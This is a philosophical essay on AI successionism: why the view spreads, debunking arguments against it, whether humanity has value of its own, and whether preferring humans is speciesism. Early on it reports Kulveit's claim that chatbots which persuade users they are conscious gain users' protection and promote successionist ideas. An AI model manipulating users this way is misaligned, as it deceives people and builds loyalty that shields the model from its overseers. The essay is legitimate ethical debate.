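Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks successionism spreads because it makes people who build AI feel better. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) treats ideas somewhat as a biologist treats genes, and asks what makes them spread whether or not they are true. Most people working on advanced AI have heard the argument that it could be catastrophic but carry on building it, and nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. The resulting strain makes them receptive to any story, such as successionism, in which their work is heroic, they are on the right side of history and the future is good.

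Kulveit lists other strains that affect more people: sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe, fear of ending up on the losing side, and the long experience that technology usually makes life better. He expects successionists to assemble their story from existing ideas, such as contempt for human failings, concern for the rights of machines, and the belief that history has a direction. Chatbots may help spread this story. Users protect a chatbot that persuades them it is conscious, and Kulveit thinks such chatbots already promote softer versions of the idea, with talk of partnership and cosmic evolution.

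He adds that successionism is only one way to relieve the strain, and not the most common. An engineer can also decide that the risk is small, or that good people should build the technology first. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who found another way. He told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying. He sounded resigned. Thinking the outcome inevitable had given him some relief, but he had not persuaded himself that it was good.

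Kulveit's theory can be tested. If it is right, the strain should grow as powerful AI gets nearer and be worst among those closest to the work, so successionism should be most common among them. A survey could compare engineers at AI companies with equally technical people in other jobs, or ask the same people before and after they join an AI company. If it found that most successionists already held the view when they applied, that would cast serious doubt on the theory. Moravec fits the theory only in part. He built robots, but he was cheerful about humans being replaced as early as 1988, when few people worried about the dangers of AI.

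One of Kulveit's readers suggested that many successionists never felt the fear or sadness that their belief is supposed to relieve, and simply assume that progress is good. Another reader, who favours a union of humans and AI, said he doesn't work in AI and so has no guilty conscience to soothe.

Rudolf Laine instead traces successionism to the surrounding culture. He begins with San Francisco, where people sleep on filthy pavements while driverless cars drive past, making it easy to conclude that everything human is broken and everything else works well. He also blames a habit of trusting procedures over people. An official who follows the approved process is safe from blame even if the result is bad, and obeying a machine would be the safest course. That habit may help explain why people want AI to govern, but it has little to do with wanting humans to disappear.

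He thinks the deepest source is a reverence for mathematics, which he feels himself. A gifted child discovers a world cleaner than the one at school, where everything eventually makes sense and patient study gives real power over nature. After years of this, she may come to feel that the best version of anything must lie outside messy human life. Laine objects that when someone finds a proof beautiful, this is evidence that a mind looking at a proof is valuable, not that the mathematics would be valuable with nobody to look at it.

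Laine also connects successionism with the widening of moral concern, which he admires. Campaigners for women's rights, racial equality and animal welfare persuaded people to care about beings they had ignored, by appealing to something more general than family or tribe. Successionists extend that concern to machines. However, the earlier campaigners never asked those who already received moral concern to give up their own claim to it.

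In a Vox podcast, the journalist Sigal Samuel argues that successionists have borrowed old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. Guillaume Verdon's talk of a "meta-religion" supports her argument, at least in his case.

These accounts can all be partly true, because they explain different things. Darwin and Moravec help explain how anyone came to have the idea, and Laine helps explain why it can seem noble. If Kulveit is right, he explains why it is spreading now and why it is spreading among these people.

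### From an idea's origin to its truth

A belief can have a disreputable origin and still be true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming about a snake biting its tail, and he was right about the structure. Laine makes the same point about his own account, saying that an idea's history does not discredit it.

But a belief's origin can affect whether someone should go on holding it. Suppose a woman reads the time from a clock in a hotel lobby, and then learns that the clock stopped yesterday. It may happen to be right. She still has no reason to trust it. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument, and Guy Kahane set out its general form in 2011. Applied to successionism, it might run as follows:

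1. Successionists believe that replacing humanity would be good because the belief relieves their discomfort.
2. It would relieve their discomfort whether or not it was true.
3. Someone who learns that a belief has such a cause should give it up, unless there are independent reasons for it.
4. There are no independent reasons for this one.
5. So successionists should give it up.

The conclusion is only that they have no good reason to believe it, so it could still be true. The second premise is easy to accept, but the first is a guess about many people's motives and is probably wrong about some of them. A critic could replace the first premise with the claim that successionists inherited their view from eugenicists, but then the second becomes harder to defend, because inherited beliefs can rest on evidence. For example, the early 20th century inherited from Darwin the discovery that no species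 is permanent, which was based on evidence.

The main problem is the fourth premise. Successionists offer reasons for their view, and the only way to know whether those reasons are good is to examine them. If they are bad, successionism fails whatever its psychological origins. If they are good, it doesn't matter why anyone first found them appealing, just as a student who studies a proof only to impress his teacher still has a reason to believe the theorem.

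When a reader pressed him on this, Kulveit replied that questions about ultimate value and the far future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer, so they tend to adopt reasons that suit what they already believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind. Derek Shiller, who defended artificial replacement in print, is close to a counterexample. But Kulveit's reply gives people a reason to check such arguments unusually carefully, especially if they have a stake in the result.

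The debunking argument works better against what successionists offer in place of reasons, such as a feeling of awe at the cosmos or the number of insiders who agree. If fifty engineers have the same motive for believing something, their agreement is not much better evidence than one engineer's opinion.

Several readers worried that the method is too easy to apply. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people who fear an AI catastrophe enjoy feeling that they know a momentous secret. One reader, who thinks catastrophe very likely, wondered whether his own belief was the comfortable one, since more bad news hardly hurts and nobody can blame him for failing to prevent the inevitable. Another remarked that most people who study how ideas spread hope to find a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong.

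A critic can also use the history of eugenics as a track record, without claiming that it caused anything. People who were confident they could rank human lives, and had the power to act on the ranking, did terrible things and were often wrong about the science. Kulveit notes that every genocidal ideology has claimed to know where history is going. This record is a good reason to refuse such power to anyone who asks for it, but it is weaker evidence about whether one kind of life could ever be better than another.

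### Attachment to humans has a history too

Successionists can turn the debunking argument against their critics. Natural selection favoured ancestors who cared about their children and their own group, and it would have done so whether or not humans had any special value. So if the origin of a belief can discredit it, the belief that humans matter for their own sake is open to the same objection.

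Hanson gives a different version of this reply in a passage that Ćirković quotes with approval. He thinks that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants", and that an instinct to fight one's descendants because they seem strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". His objection is that the instinct fails by evolution's own standard, not that it evolved. But natural selection in the ordinary sense favours whatever gets genes copied, and an AI carries nobody's genes. By that standard, a species that left only machines behind would have failed as completely as one that left nothing. Hanson's argument depends on Moravec's idea that culture counts as inheritance, and we have no reason to expect natural selection to have shaped our instincts to fit that idea. Even if it had, we could still ask whether what evolution favours is good.

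The general form of the reply doesn't depend on Hanson, and it also applies to successionists. Admiration for intelligence presumably evolved because clever allies were worth having, and the dislike of pain, which anyone who adds up welfare relies on, presumably evolved too. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has influenced human values so thoroughly that it would be a remarkable coincidence if we had found any moral truths that exist independently of us. If she is right, nobody gains an advantage by pointing to the origin of someone else's values.

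Street concluded that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. On that view, an attachment to humanity needs no further justification, just as a father doesn't need proof that his daughter is better than other children to love her. Jonathan Schell thought of human worth in much this way. But people's attitudes differ. One of Laine's readers felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and on this view nobody can say he is mistaken.

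Someone who loves humanity and wants it to continue can admit that the love has a cause and go on loving. But people who argue, as Sutton does, from "the point of view of the universe" are asking others to give up what they love because something else would be better, and they need a reason to think that is true. Anyone who holds that humanity is worth preserving regardless of how people feel about it also needs a reason to think so.

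## Can the human species be valuable for its own sake?

Many people think it would be terrible for humanity to end, even painlessly, but don't think anyone ought to have a child just because the child would be happy. If one possible child's happiness is no reason to create her, it is hard to see how the happiness of trillions of possible people could be the reason to keep humanity going.

Johann Frick offers a way to keep both beliefs in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He thinks people have reason to preserve humanity itself, and that they need new people because humanity can't last without them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

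1. Humanity has final value.
2. The fitting response to a thing with final value is to preserve it, which is different from making as much of it as possible.
3. Humanity can last only if there are new generations.
4. So people have a reason to make sure that there are new generations, although they don't owe this to the people who would be born.

Someone who loves Siberian tigers wants the species to survive, but doesn't want as many tigers as the planet could hold. Similarly, a flourishing population of one billion humans might sustain what is valuable about humanity as well as ten billion could. On this view, it is also no loss if nobody ever creates Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives.

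Frick supports the first premise by comparing humanity with other things that seem worth preserving for their own sake, such as great works of art and wonders of nature. He also points to human capacities, including language, moral understanding, art and science. Appealing to these capacities is a problem for the human-specific view, because machines that had them should be valuable too. But such machines would not automatically be a substitute for humanity, just as building a second cathedral as fine as Chartres would not make it permissible to demolish the first.

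Frick's argument therefore counts against replacing humanity with machines, even if the machines are as valuable as we are. A strong enough reason for replacement could still outweigh the reason to preserve humanity.

Frick's argument may also leave some room for a successor to humanity. He imagines humans living as separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware of the others. He thinks the species would survive, but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. As Finneron-Burns remarks, this makes humanity sound almost like a corporate body, independent of the people in it. Machines that knew our history and meant to continue it would preserve something that those generations lack. Frick doesn't specify what exactly has to survive, so we can't tell from his argument alone how much that would count for.

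### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen was a socialist political philosopher, but he was conservative about valuable things, including his Oxford college, All Souls. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when people could replace it with something more valuable.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a slightly better one. Cohen thought this person treats the old statue as a mere vessel for beauty. Applied to humanity, the argument goes:

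1. Humanity is valuable for its own sake.
2. Anyone willing to swap a valuable thing for a slightly better one cares only about the value in it, and so treats the thing as a means to having more value in the world.
3. People should not treat a thing that is valuable for its own sake as a mere means.
4. So people have reason to keep humanity even if they could replace it with something slightly better.

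Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could justify a replacement. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of a collection of Cohen's essays, Bader gives a formula for this condition, in which the gain in value has to be greater than the extra value the old thing has as the particular thing it is. This extra value is the *V* in the earlier comparison between a human future worth 100 and a machine future worth 120. If *V* is 30, people should keep humanity rather than accept the machine future worth 120, but they should accept one worth 140. Cohen's view therefore counts against machine successors but doesn't rule them out.

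Bader doubts that extra value is the right way to explain why something is irreplaceable. Once the machines exist, they are particular valuable things too, and may have an extra 30 of their own. Before the replacement, people would be giving up 130 to get 120, so they ought to refuse. Afterwards, the world would in that case have lost 130 and gained 150, so anyone looking back should be glad it happened.

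The view could also make a bad choice permanent. Suppose engineers could build either a successor worth 120 or a better one worth 140. Humanity should refuse to be replaced by the first but accept the second. But if the first takes over by mistake, Cohen's principle would protect it as firmly as it had protected us. Its own extra value would bring it up to 150, so nobody should replace it with the better one.

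Bader finds another odd implication in Cohen's treatment of future things. Cohen thought that people can respect or mistreat things that don't exist yet, as well as things that do. So if one valuable thing will replace another whatever anyone does, the bias applies equally to both, and nobody has reason for regret. Sutton's claim that AI succession is inevitable would then be a consolation, if true. That seems wrong, because people reasonably grieve for a parent whose death no one could have prevented, even if a grandchild is born the same week.

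Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status people must respect. Nebel develops a similar idea. He agrees with Cohen that people should care about valuable things and not just the value in them, but he doubts that this alone makes replacement wrong. A collector who loses one of Princess Diana's dresses while acquiring another may have little to regret, and she needn't regard either dress as a mere means. Cohen's principle also applies to too many things, since nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available.

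Nebel proposes instead that people have reason to preserve a thing if it is worth caring about for its own sake and continuing to exist would be good *for it*. A woman who lives longer usually has a better life. Nebel thinks that friendships, sculptures and ecosystems can also benefit from lasting, though he admits that people may reasonably disagree. But coming into existence is not better for a thing than never existing.

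If humanity resembles a friendship in this respect, extinction would be bad for humanity, while machines that were never built would lose nothing. People would then have a reason to refuse to replace humanity with machines, without showing that humans are better. Machines would gain similar protection once they existed, if they were worth caring about for their own sake.

This is more convincing than Cohen's own argument, but it requires that things can go well or badly for a species and not only for its members. When people say that the 20th century was bad for the tiger, they may just mean that it was bad for individual tigers.

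Nebel's view also does better than Cohen's when something valuable has already been lost. Nebel imagines All Souls College changing so much that it admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. A conservative would surely want the old college back, but Cohen's principle favours whatever exists now. Likewise, if machines replaced us and kept a store of human embryos, Cohen's principle would give them a reason to preserve themselves but no reason to bring us back. On Nebel's view, they might have a reason to bring us back if existing again would be good for humanity.

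Some philosophers doubt that Cohen's examples call for a special principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants only the best results can explain many of these examples by counting a thing's history as part of its value, as the owner of the grandmother's watch does. *Conservatism Reconsidered* also argues that Cohen's cases don't favour his principle over more ordinary theories, but it describes a different case that does. If history matters in this way, a newly built machine would lack the value that humanity's past gives it, unless Moravec is right that machines would inherit that past.

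### Wanting things to last

Scheffler (2012) began his Berkeley lectures, *The Afterlife*, with what people value now. He asked his audience to imagine that they would live out their natural lives, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after they died. In *Death and the Afterlife*, the 2013 book based on the lectures, "afterlife" refers to other people living on after we die and has no religious meaning.

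Scheffler took another scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, so the scenario resembles the replacement case without the machines. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), James's characters become listless and depressed, and lose interest even in food, sex and nature.

Scheffler conjectured that many people would respond similarly. Cholbi (2015) quotes his prediction that many things "would come to matter to us less", because people would see less reason to do them and doubt that they were worthwhile. Someone seeking a cancer cure that might take fifty years to find would have an obvious reason to stop, but a composer might stop too, for a less obvious reason.

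Scheffler also thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Together with a few other premises, this gives an argument for the survival of humanity:

1. People who value something want it to last, and if it is worth valuing, they have reason to preserve it.
2. People value many human activities, such as science, music and religious traditions, and these are worth valuing.
3. The activities can last only if someone continues them.
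4. So people have reason to want there to be someone who will.

That "someone" might be a machine, so this argument allows a successor that continues our practices, though machines could continue some practices better than others. They could work on the theorems that human mathematicians left unproved, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer. They could play football, though much of the interest lies in what human legs can do. Ten machines could recite the Kaddish, the Jewish mourners' prayer, but few rabbis would count them as the ten Jewish adults it requires.

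According to the MIT notes, Scheffler thinks that taking part in a tradition lets people see themselves as custodians of its values for the future. A custodian cares who takes over, and might accept a machine that loved the tradition, as Čapek's Alquist accepted the two robots in love, but not one that merely stored it. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler added that many people love humanity itself and want it to survive for that reason. Machines that continued human practices would not satisfy those people, because the humanity they loved would be gone.

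Scheffler's argument depends heavily on people's attitudes. People in the novel's infertile world are miserable, but in the replacement case nobody grieves. If the last humans no longer care whether more humans follow them, the argument provides little basis for criticizing them. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, ties the reason to preserve things even more closely to attachment, because breaking an attachment is painful. In the replacement case, people may no longer have any such attachment.

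Nebel thinks this is a general weakness in Scheffler's view. People would have reason to save a great work of art even if nobody appreciated it. A defender of Scheffler could answer that the last humans *ought* to mind that humanity is ending. But then the reason comes from humanity's value, not from anyone's attachment to it, so the defender still needs an argument like Frick's.

Knowing that humanity will end some day doesn't usually make people's lives seem pointless. In a reply printed with Scheffler's lectures, the philosopher Susan Wolf asked why a nearer end should be so different. She hoped that people facing it would still find reasons to make music and look after one another. If she is right, our activities depend less on future people than Scheffler believes, though people facing extinction could still reasonably be sorry that no one would come after them.

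### The dignity of a person and the value of a species

Opponents of machine successors often appeal to human dignity, which is different from the value of the species. The most prominent recent religious statement on AI, the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo XIV signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII condemned employers who used workers as mere instruments for making money.

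Catholic teaching holds that God made each human being in his image, so each has a dignity that doesn't depend on ability. A person with severe brain damage keeps this dignity, and a machine would not gain it by being cleverer than people. The Catholic view is therefore specific to humans in a way that Kant's was not. But it concerns the worth of each human being, and it doesn't follow that there must always be human beings on Earth.

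Augustine discussed that question around the year 401 in *On the Good of Marriage*. Some people had asked him how the human race would survive if everybody gave up sex. He replied that he wished everybody would, as long as they did it out of love and with a pure heart, because then the City of God would fill up and the world would end sooner. Sidgwick called nearly the same choice the greatest of conceivable crimes. Augustine could welcome it because he believed human beings live for ever. He expected God to end history and was not proposing to leave the Earth to anything else. Many Christians would also say humanity should continue because Genesis commands people to "be fruitful, and multiply", but that reason depends on God's command and not on anybody's dignity.

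Respect for each person's dignity rules out most ways machines might replace humanity, because it forbids killing people, sterilising them by force or tricking them into giving up their future. But it doesn't rule out the replacement case, in which people all treat each other with respect and humanity still dies out.

Dignity and the survival of the species can also conflict. A government might respond to falling birth rates by forcing women to have children. This could save the species, but it would grossly violate the women's dignity. Frick's argument doesn't support such a policy. It gives humanity as a whole a reason to continue, but a couple who don't want children have good reasons of their own, and usually plenty of other people do. If almost nobody wanted children, the reason to continue would become more pressing. Governments could then make it easier to be a parent and try to persuade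 people, but they would still have no right to use force.

### Does it matter when humanity ends?

James Lenman, in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. Anyone arguing for delaying extinction therefore has to show that it would be worse for it to come sooner, not just that it is bad. Lenman argues that this is hard to show from an impersonal, timeless point of view, especially for anyone who thinks it doesn't matter how many humans there are.

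Suppose everyone lives for 100 years and the same number of people will live in either of two possible futures:

10 billion people at a time for 1,000 years = 100 billion lives

1 billion people at a time for 10,000 years = 100 billion lives

It is not obvious what makes the second future better when both are viewed from outside time. Sidgwick need not prefer it, because he counted happiness, and on his view a longer future is better only if it contains more happiness. The objection is a bigger problem for Frick, who says that numbers don't matter and so has to explain why duration does.

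One possible explanation is that an early end would leave human history incomplete, like a novel without its last chapters. Lenman denies that human history has any natural shape of this kind. Nebel thinks that a conversation or a piece of music can have a proper end, after which continuing does it no good. If humanity had a proper end, replacing humanity at that point might be harmless. But if Lenman is right, a successionist can't claim that humanity has reached such an end.

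It may be better to stop judging extinction from a point of view outside time. A man who wants his sick wife to recover doesn't first ask whether, across all of time, she has already lived long enough. Lenman himself thinks that people have good reasons to care when humanity ends, but that they have them as members of particular generations, with their own children and projects. Those reasons are enough to justify opposing extinction in our own time, but they don't establish that humanity has a value that would give even an outsider a reason to preserve it.

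Frick could also accept Finneron-Burns's contractualist conclusion that extinction is not *wrong* if everyone freely chooses it. She uses T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, which he meant to cover what people owe to one another. He allowed that there are other reasons, such as reasons not to destroy a natural wonder for no good purpose. Painless, voluntary extinction might therefore wrong nobody and still destroy something valuable. But if it wrongs nobody, the last generation can reasonably ask why anyone should blame them for it. Finneron-Burns's argument is compatible with Frick's reason to preserve humanity, but it limits what people can demand of each other on that basis.

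Frick and Finneron-Burns both assume that people who never exist are not harmed by this and so have no claim to be created. Simon Beard and Kaczmarek object to this assumption in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. If it is false, extinction might wrong an enormous number of possible people. But defending humanity on this basis would be risky, because if merely possible humans have claims to exist, then merely possible machines with good lives presumably do too, and there could be far more of them.

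### Which changes could humanity survive?

Anyone who wants to preserve the human species needs some idea of what would count as preserving it. Biologists have no single definition of a species. Under a common one, two populations belong to the same species if they can interbreed and have fertile offspring. Yet many biologists classify Neanderthals as a separate species, even though most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. The test is even less useful for deciding whether our descendants a million years from now will belong to our species, since no one will be able to carry it out.

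A thing can be valuable even if its boundaries are vague. Latin gradually turned into Italian, French and Spanish, and nobody can name the day when people stopped speaking it. That is very different from a language dying out with its last speaker. Someone can regret a language dying out without knowing exactly when a changing language becomes a new one.

It is harder to decide which changes to welcome. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, ask whether Cohen's view gives people a reason not to improve themselves with drugs or genetic technology. They conclude that it provides no sweeping objection. It may even support some enhancements that preserve valuable features of human beings, though it may also limit how people should pursue them. For example, a treatment that kept old people's memories intact would change human bodies to preserve something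 people already value.

Bernal's scheme is harder to classify than the replacement case, in which the humans are gone and the machines are a separate population. Suppose that over ten generations people replace more and more of their brains and bodies with machinery, until nobody has any living tissue. Each generation raises and teaches the next, and none dies out.

A person who values humanity for its own sake could say that it survives the replacement case because its history is unbroken. But then she cares more about continuity than about human biology, and she has to explain why machines that people built and taught from the start would not continue the same history. If she says instead that humanity has died out, she has to explain why biology matters. Finneron-Burns's appeal to kinship may not help much, since each generation would presumably feel kinship with its own children. "Preserve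 the human species" is therefore too vague to guide people through a long series of small changes, though this doesn't make the replacement case acceptable.

### The weight of suffering

Even if humanity has final value, one has to ask how much suffering that value could justify. Return to the earlier calculation, in which *V* is the value of humanity's continued existence over and above anyone's welfare. Suppose that misery outweighs happiness in the human future by 50 units, and that *V* is 30:

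Value of the human future: −50 + 30 = −20

An empty world has a value of zero, so on these figures it would be better for humanity to end. One could avoid this result by claiming that no amount of suffering can outweigh *V*. But that would mean people ought to keep humanity going through any amount of torture, as long as something recognisably human survives, and hardly anyone believes that.

Frick can deal with the worst cases, since he wants to sustain a flourishing humanity, and *V* would shrink if every human life were wretched. This helps less when some beings flourish and others suffer for it. Humans now kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, many of which have spent their lives in crowded sheds. A civilisation could have good music, just laws and a love of learning, and still treat animals this way for a million years. Or it could depend on conscious machines that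 it treated badly. In either case, *V* would remain high because the humans were doing well, but there would also be a great deal of suffering.

The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons for prolonging the human species are partial, meaning that they come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, which apply to anyone whatever they love, but he is reasonably confident that these will eventually favour hastening extinction. Our descendants would then face a conflict, possibly a tragic one, between duties to what they love and a duty to end the species. If Frick is right, the conflict would be harder than Handfield describes, because our descendants would also have an impartial reason to prolong the species.

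## Is it prejudice to prefer humans to equally able machines?

Many people would refuse to let machines replace humanity, even if the machines could be just as clever and happy, simply because humans are their own kind. But racists also favour their own kind, and hardly anyone now accepts that as an excuse. When Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist", he was accusing him of a similar mistake.

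The accusation comes from animal ethics. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" around 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer, in *All Animals Are Equal*, the book's first chapter, compares speciesism with racism. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If two beings have similar interests, people should give those interests equal weight.
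2. Racists break this rule by giving less weight to the interests of people of another race.
3. Species is no better a reason than race for giving a similar interest less weight.
4. So someone who discounts an animal's pain because the animal isn't human makes the same mistake as a racist.

Giving two beings' interests equal weight doesn't mean treating them the same way. Hopster (2019) explains in *The Speciesism Debate* that two starving animals have an equal interest in relief but may need different food.

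Successionists extend the argument to machines, saying that if species doesn't matter, neither does being made of flesh. Vox reports that Daniel Faggella objected at the New York symposium to tying "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

Singer's argument against speciesism gives successionists less support than they need. It concerns interests, and a machine that feels nothing has none, so it isn't speciesist to prefer humans to brilliant but unconscious machines. If machines do have feelings, their interests count equally with ours, but ours still count in full. Singer also quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton, despite his superior understanding, was "not therefore lord of the property or persons of others". Singer uses the remark against people who exploit animals for being less intelligent, but it is an equal problem for anyone who thinks that the most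 intelligent beings should inherit the Earth.

In the replacement case, however, the machines take nothing from anybody. Singer's argument doesn't settle whether wanting humans to continue would still be a prejudice.

### Williams on the human prejudice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams wrote the best-known defence of favouring humans, *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He begins by denying that the universe has a point of view. Many Renaissance writers believed that humans were splendidly important in the scheme of things. Luther believed that their wretchedness was important, and Bertrand Russell sometimes wrote as if their smallness was. Williams thinks they all wrongly assumed that there is a test of cosmic importance for humans to pass or fail.

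If this argument is right, Richard Sutton can't appeal to "the point of view of the universe" in favour of machine successors, and nobody can appeal to it in favour of humans.

Williams next argues that humans are important *to humans*, and that this is reason enough to put them first. Someone who does so needn't believe that humans matter more in any absolute sense. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking anything else about them.

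A critic will say that "they're human" is no better a reason than "they're white". Williams replies that people have used the two reasons differently. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral, and these false claims helped to sustain racism and sexism. People who say "she's a human being" usually don't offer a further reason of this kind. Williams concedes that this difference doesn't prove their preference innocent, since a prejudice might be too deep for anyone to give reasons for it.

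Williams then asks what would make a better reason. Singer would look at whether a being is self-aware and rational, qualities that philosophers group together as "personhood". But why should those qualities count if being human doesn't? One answer is that we care about them, but we care about human beings too. Another is that the world is simply better if it contains rational beings. Williams thinks this answer brings back the universe's point of view. In his opinion, the universe favors neither humans nor insects, which are as spectacular a product of evolution as we are.

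Finally, Williams imagines the arrival of aliens who are benevolent, reasonable, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species causes trouble, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". If the aliens then concluded that things would never improve in this part of the universe until humans were gone, collaborators who hesitated couldn't be sure that their hesitation wasn't just another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left to ask these collaborators is "Which side are you on?"

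He takes the story to show that people already have an ethical idea of loyalty to their species. They rarely need to put it into words, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to loyalty to its own species.

Some successionists make almost exactly the proposal that Williams's aliens make, though he was not writing about AI. His question makes people notice what they would be agreeing to if they treated every attachment to humanity as a bias. It doesn't prove the resisters right, since a supporter of an unjust government could ask the same thing.

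### The replies of Singer and Savulescu

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams and quotes replies from Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Singer replies, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could decide to remove humanity. But if removing humanity were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should reject our tribal instinct and accept the judgement.

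Savulescu holds that personhood is what matters, and he sometimes says that moral status comes in degrees. He accepts that on such a view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". He also thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line. He would let humans resist the aliens out of self-interest, even if morality required them to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be *morally* justified.

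If cleverer people have a greater right to live, then racists who thought black people less intelligent were applying a sound principle to a false belief. Jefferson rejected that principle in his remark about Newton. So someone who opposes racism because all people are equal can't use Savulescu's scale to argue for superior machines.

Savulescu's better objection is that one can think personhood matters more than species without believing in a cosmic point of view. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, and one can hold that this gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whether or not anybody cares. Grau answers that if there are reasons of this kind, there could also be one to care about humanity. Both points seem right. If there is no cosmic point of view, each side still has to argue for what it values.

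Williams had also attacked the "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. He thought that anyone who took on so much suffering would find it unbearable and annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both replied that the observer would take on the world's happiness as well. Grau doubts that happiness would help, and compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child.

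This is the weakest part of Williams's case. To be impartial, a health minister has to weigh the harm done by malaria fairly against the harm done by cancer, but she can do that without feeling every patient's pain.

Savulescu's last objection is that species is arbitrary. Whether two creatures can interbreed, or what their chromosomes look like, seems to have nothing to do with how much they matter. If we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't be very bothered, and Savulescu concludes that species isn't what we care about. Grau agrees that we wouldn't be bothered, but thinks this is because we would still count our silicon neighbours as human. People had an idea of a human being long before they knew about genes, and he thinks Williams is defending that older idea.

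This answers the objection that the preference is arbitrary, but it makes the preference less specific to humans. If silicon neighbours can be human because they have always lived among us, then robots that grew up among us might eventually count as human too. A separate population of machines that outlived us would have a much weaker claim to be human.

### Fellow humans and possible persons

Cora Diamond explained the older idea of a human being in *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978). She was a vegetarian but thought Singer had given the wrong argument for vegetarianism. People don't eat their dead, even those who died in car accidents and whose flesh would be good to eat. The interests of the dead can't explain this, because the dead feel nothing, and neither can their intelligence. In Diamond's view, people learn what a human being is partly by learning that humans are not something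 to eat, and also by naming babies and holding funerals. These practices don't depend on a prior belief that humans have some valuable property.

She thought this could include animals too. People can come to see an animal as a fellow creature, which gives them a reason to spare it that doesn't depend on its abilities. She also thought someone with a severe mental disability shares in human life as fully as anyone else, even if he can't understand much of it.

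Diamond describes more accurately than Singer how people think about humans. But people can be wrong about who deserves the treatment their customs prescribe. Slave traders listed people as cargo, and Buddhist priests in Japan have held funerals for robot dogs, which presumably felt nothing. If a machine could suffer, it would matter how we treated it, whatever our customs were.

Shelly Kagan answers the charge of speciesism differently, by denying that most people are speciesists. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, quotes his example of Superman, who is in agony from Kryptonite and may die. Superman isn't human, but Kagan doubts that people think this makes his pain less important. Kagan concludes that people care about whether someone is a person, which he defines as being self-aware and at least minimally rational.

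This leaves a problem, because most people think a human with a severe cognitive disability matters more than an animal with similar abilities, even if neither is a person. Kagan suggests that the human matters more because they *could have been* a person if their early development had gone differently. Kagan calls such humans "modal persons", but in *What's Wrong with Speciesism* he says he isn't confident that this view can be adequately defended. Singer replied in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that defenders of natural law had long held a similar view, which had already drawn considerable criticism.

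If Kagan is right, machines that are persons would matter as much as Superman does. Anyone who objects to replacing humans with such machines would then need a reason other than that the machines' interests count for less.

McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, asks why someone who could once have become a person should matter more than someone who still can. If potential also counts, a dog might qualify as soon as scientists find a genetic treatment that could gradually turn it into a person. The problem would be worse for software. If programs can be persons, engineers could perhaps turn almost any program into one by adding enough to it, yet nobody thinks a spreadsheet has moral status for this reason. Kagan could answer that the result would be a different program, but he would then need to explain when a changed program is still the same program.

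Jaquet also thinks Kagan is wrong about most people. In a study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, participants were asked to imagine aliens called Atlans, whose minds were much like ours. Participants could save either a human or an Atlan from death. Only a third said they would toss a coin, and more than half said they would save the human. When the alternative was a newly discovered ape with similar abilities, 85 per cent said they would save the human.

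The first result isn't decisive against Kagan. A father who saves his own daughter from a fire doesn't have to think that the other children's lives are worth less, and participants may likewise have favored humans without thinking that the Atlan's lives are worth less. The second result is harder to explain by family feeling, because an ape is far more closely related to us than any alien. Perhaps participants were applying their low opinion of animals to a creature that didn't deserve it. If so, at least some of the preference for humans was prejudice.

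### Loyalty without a claim to be better

Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, concedes to successionists that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value on which only biological humans count. But she opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

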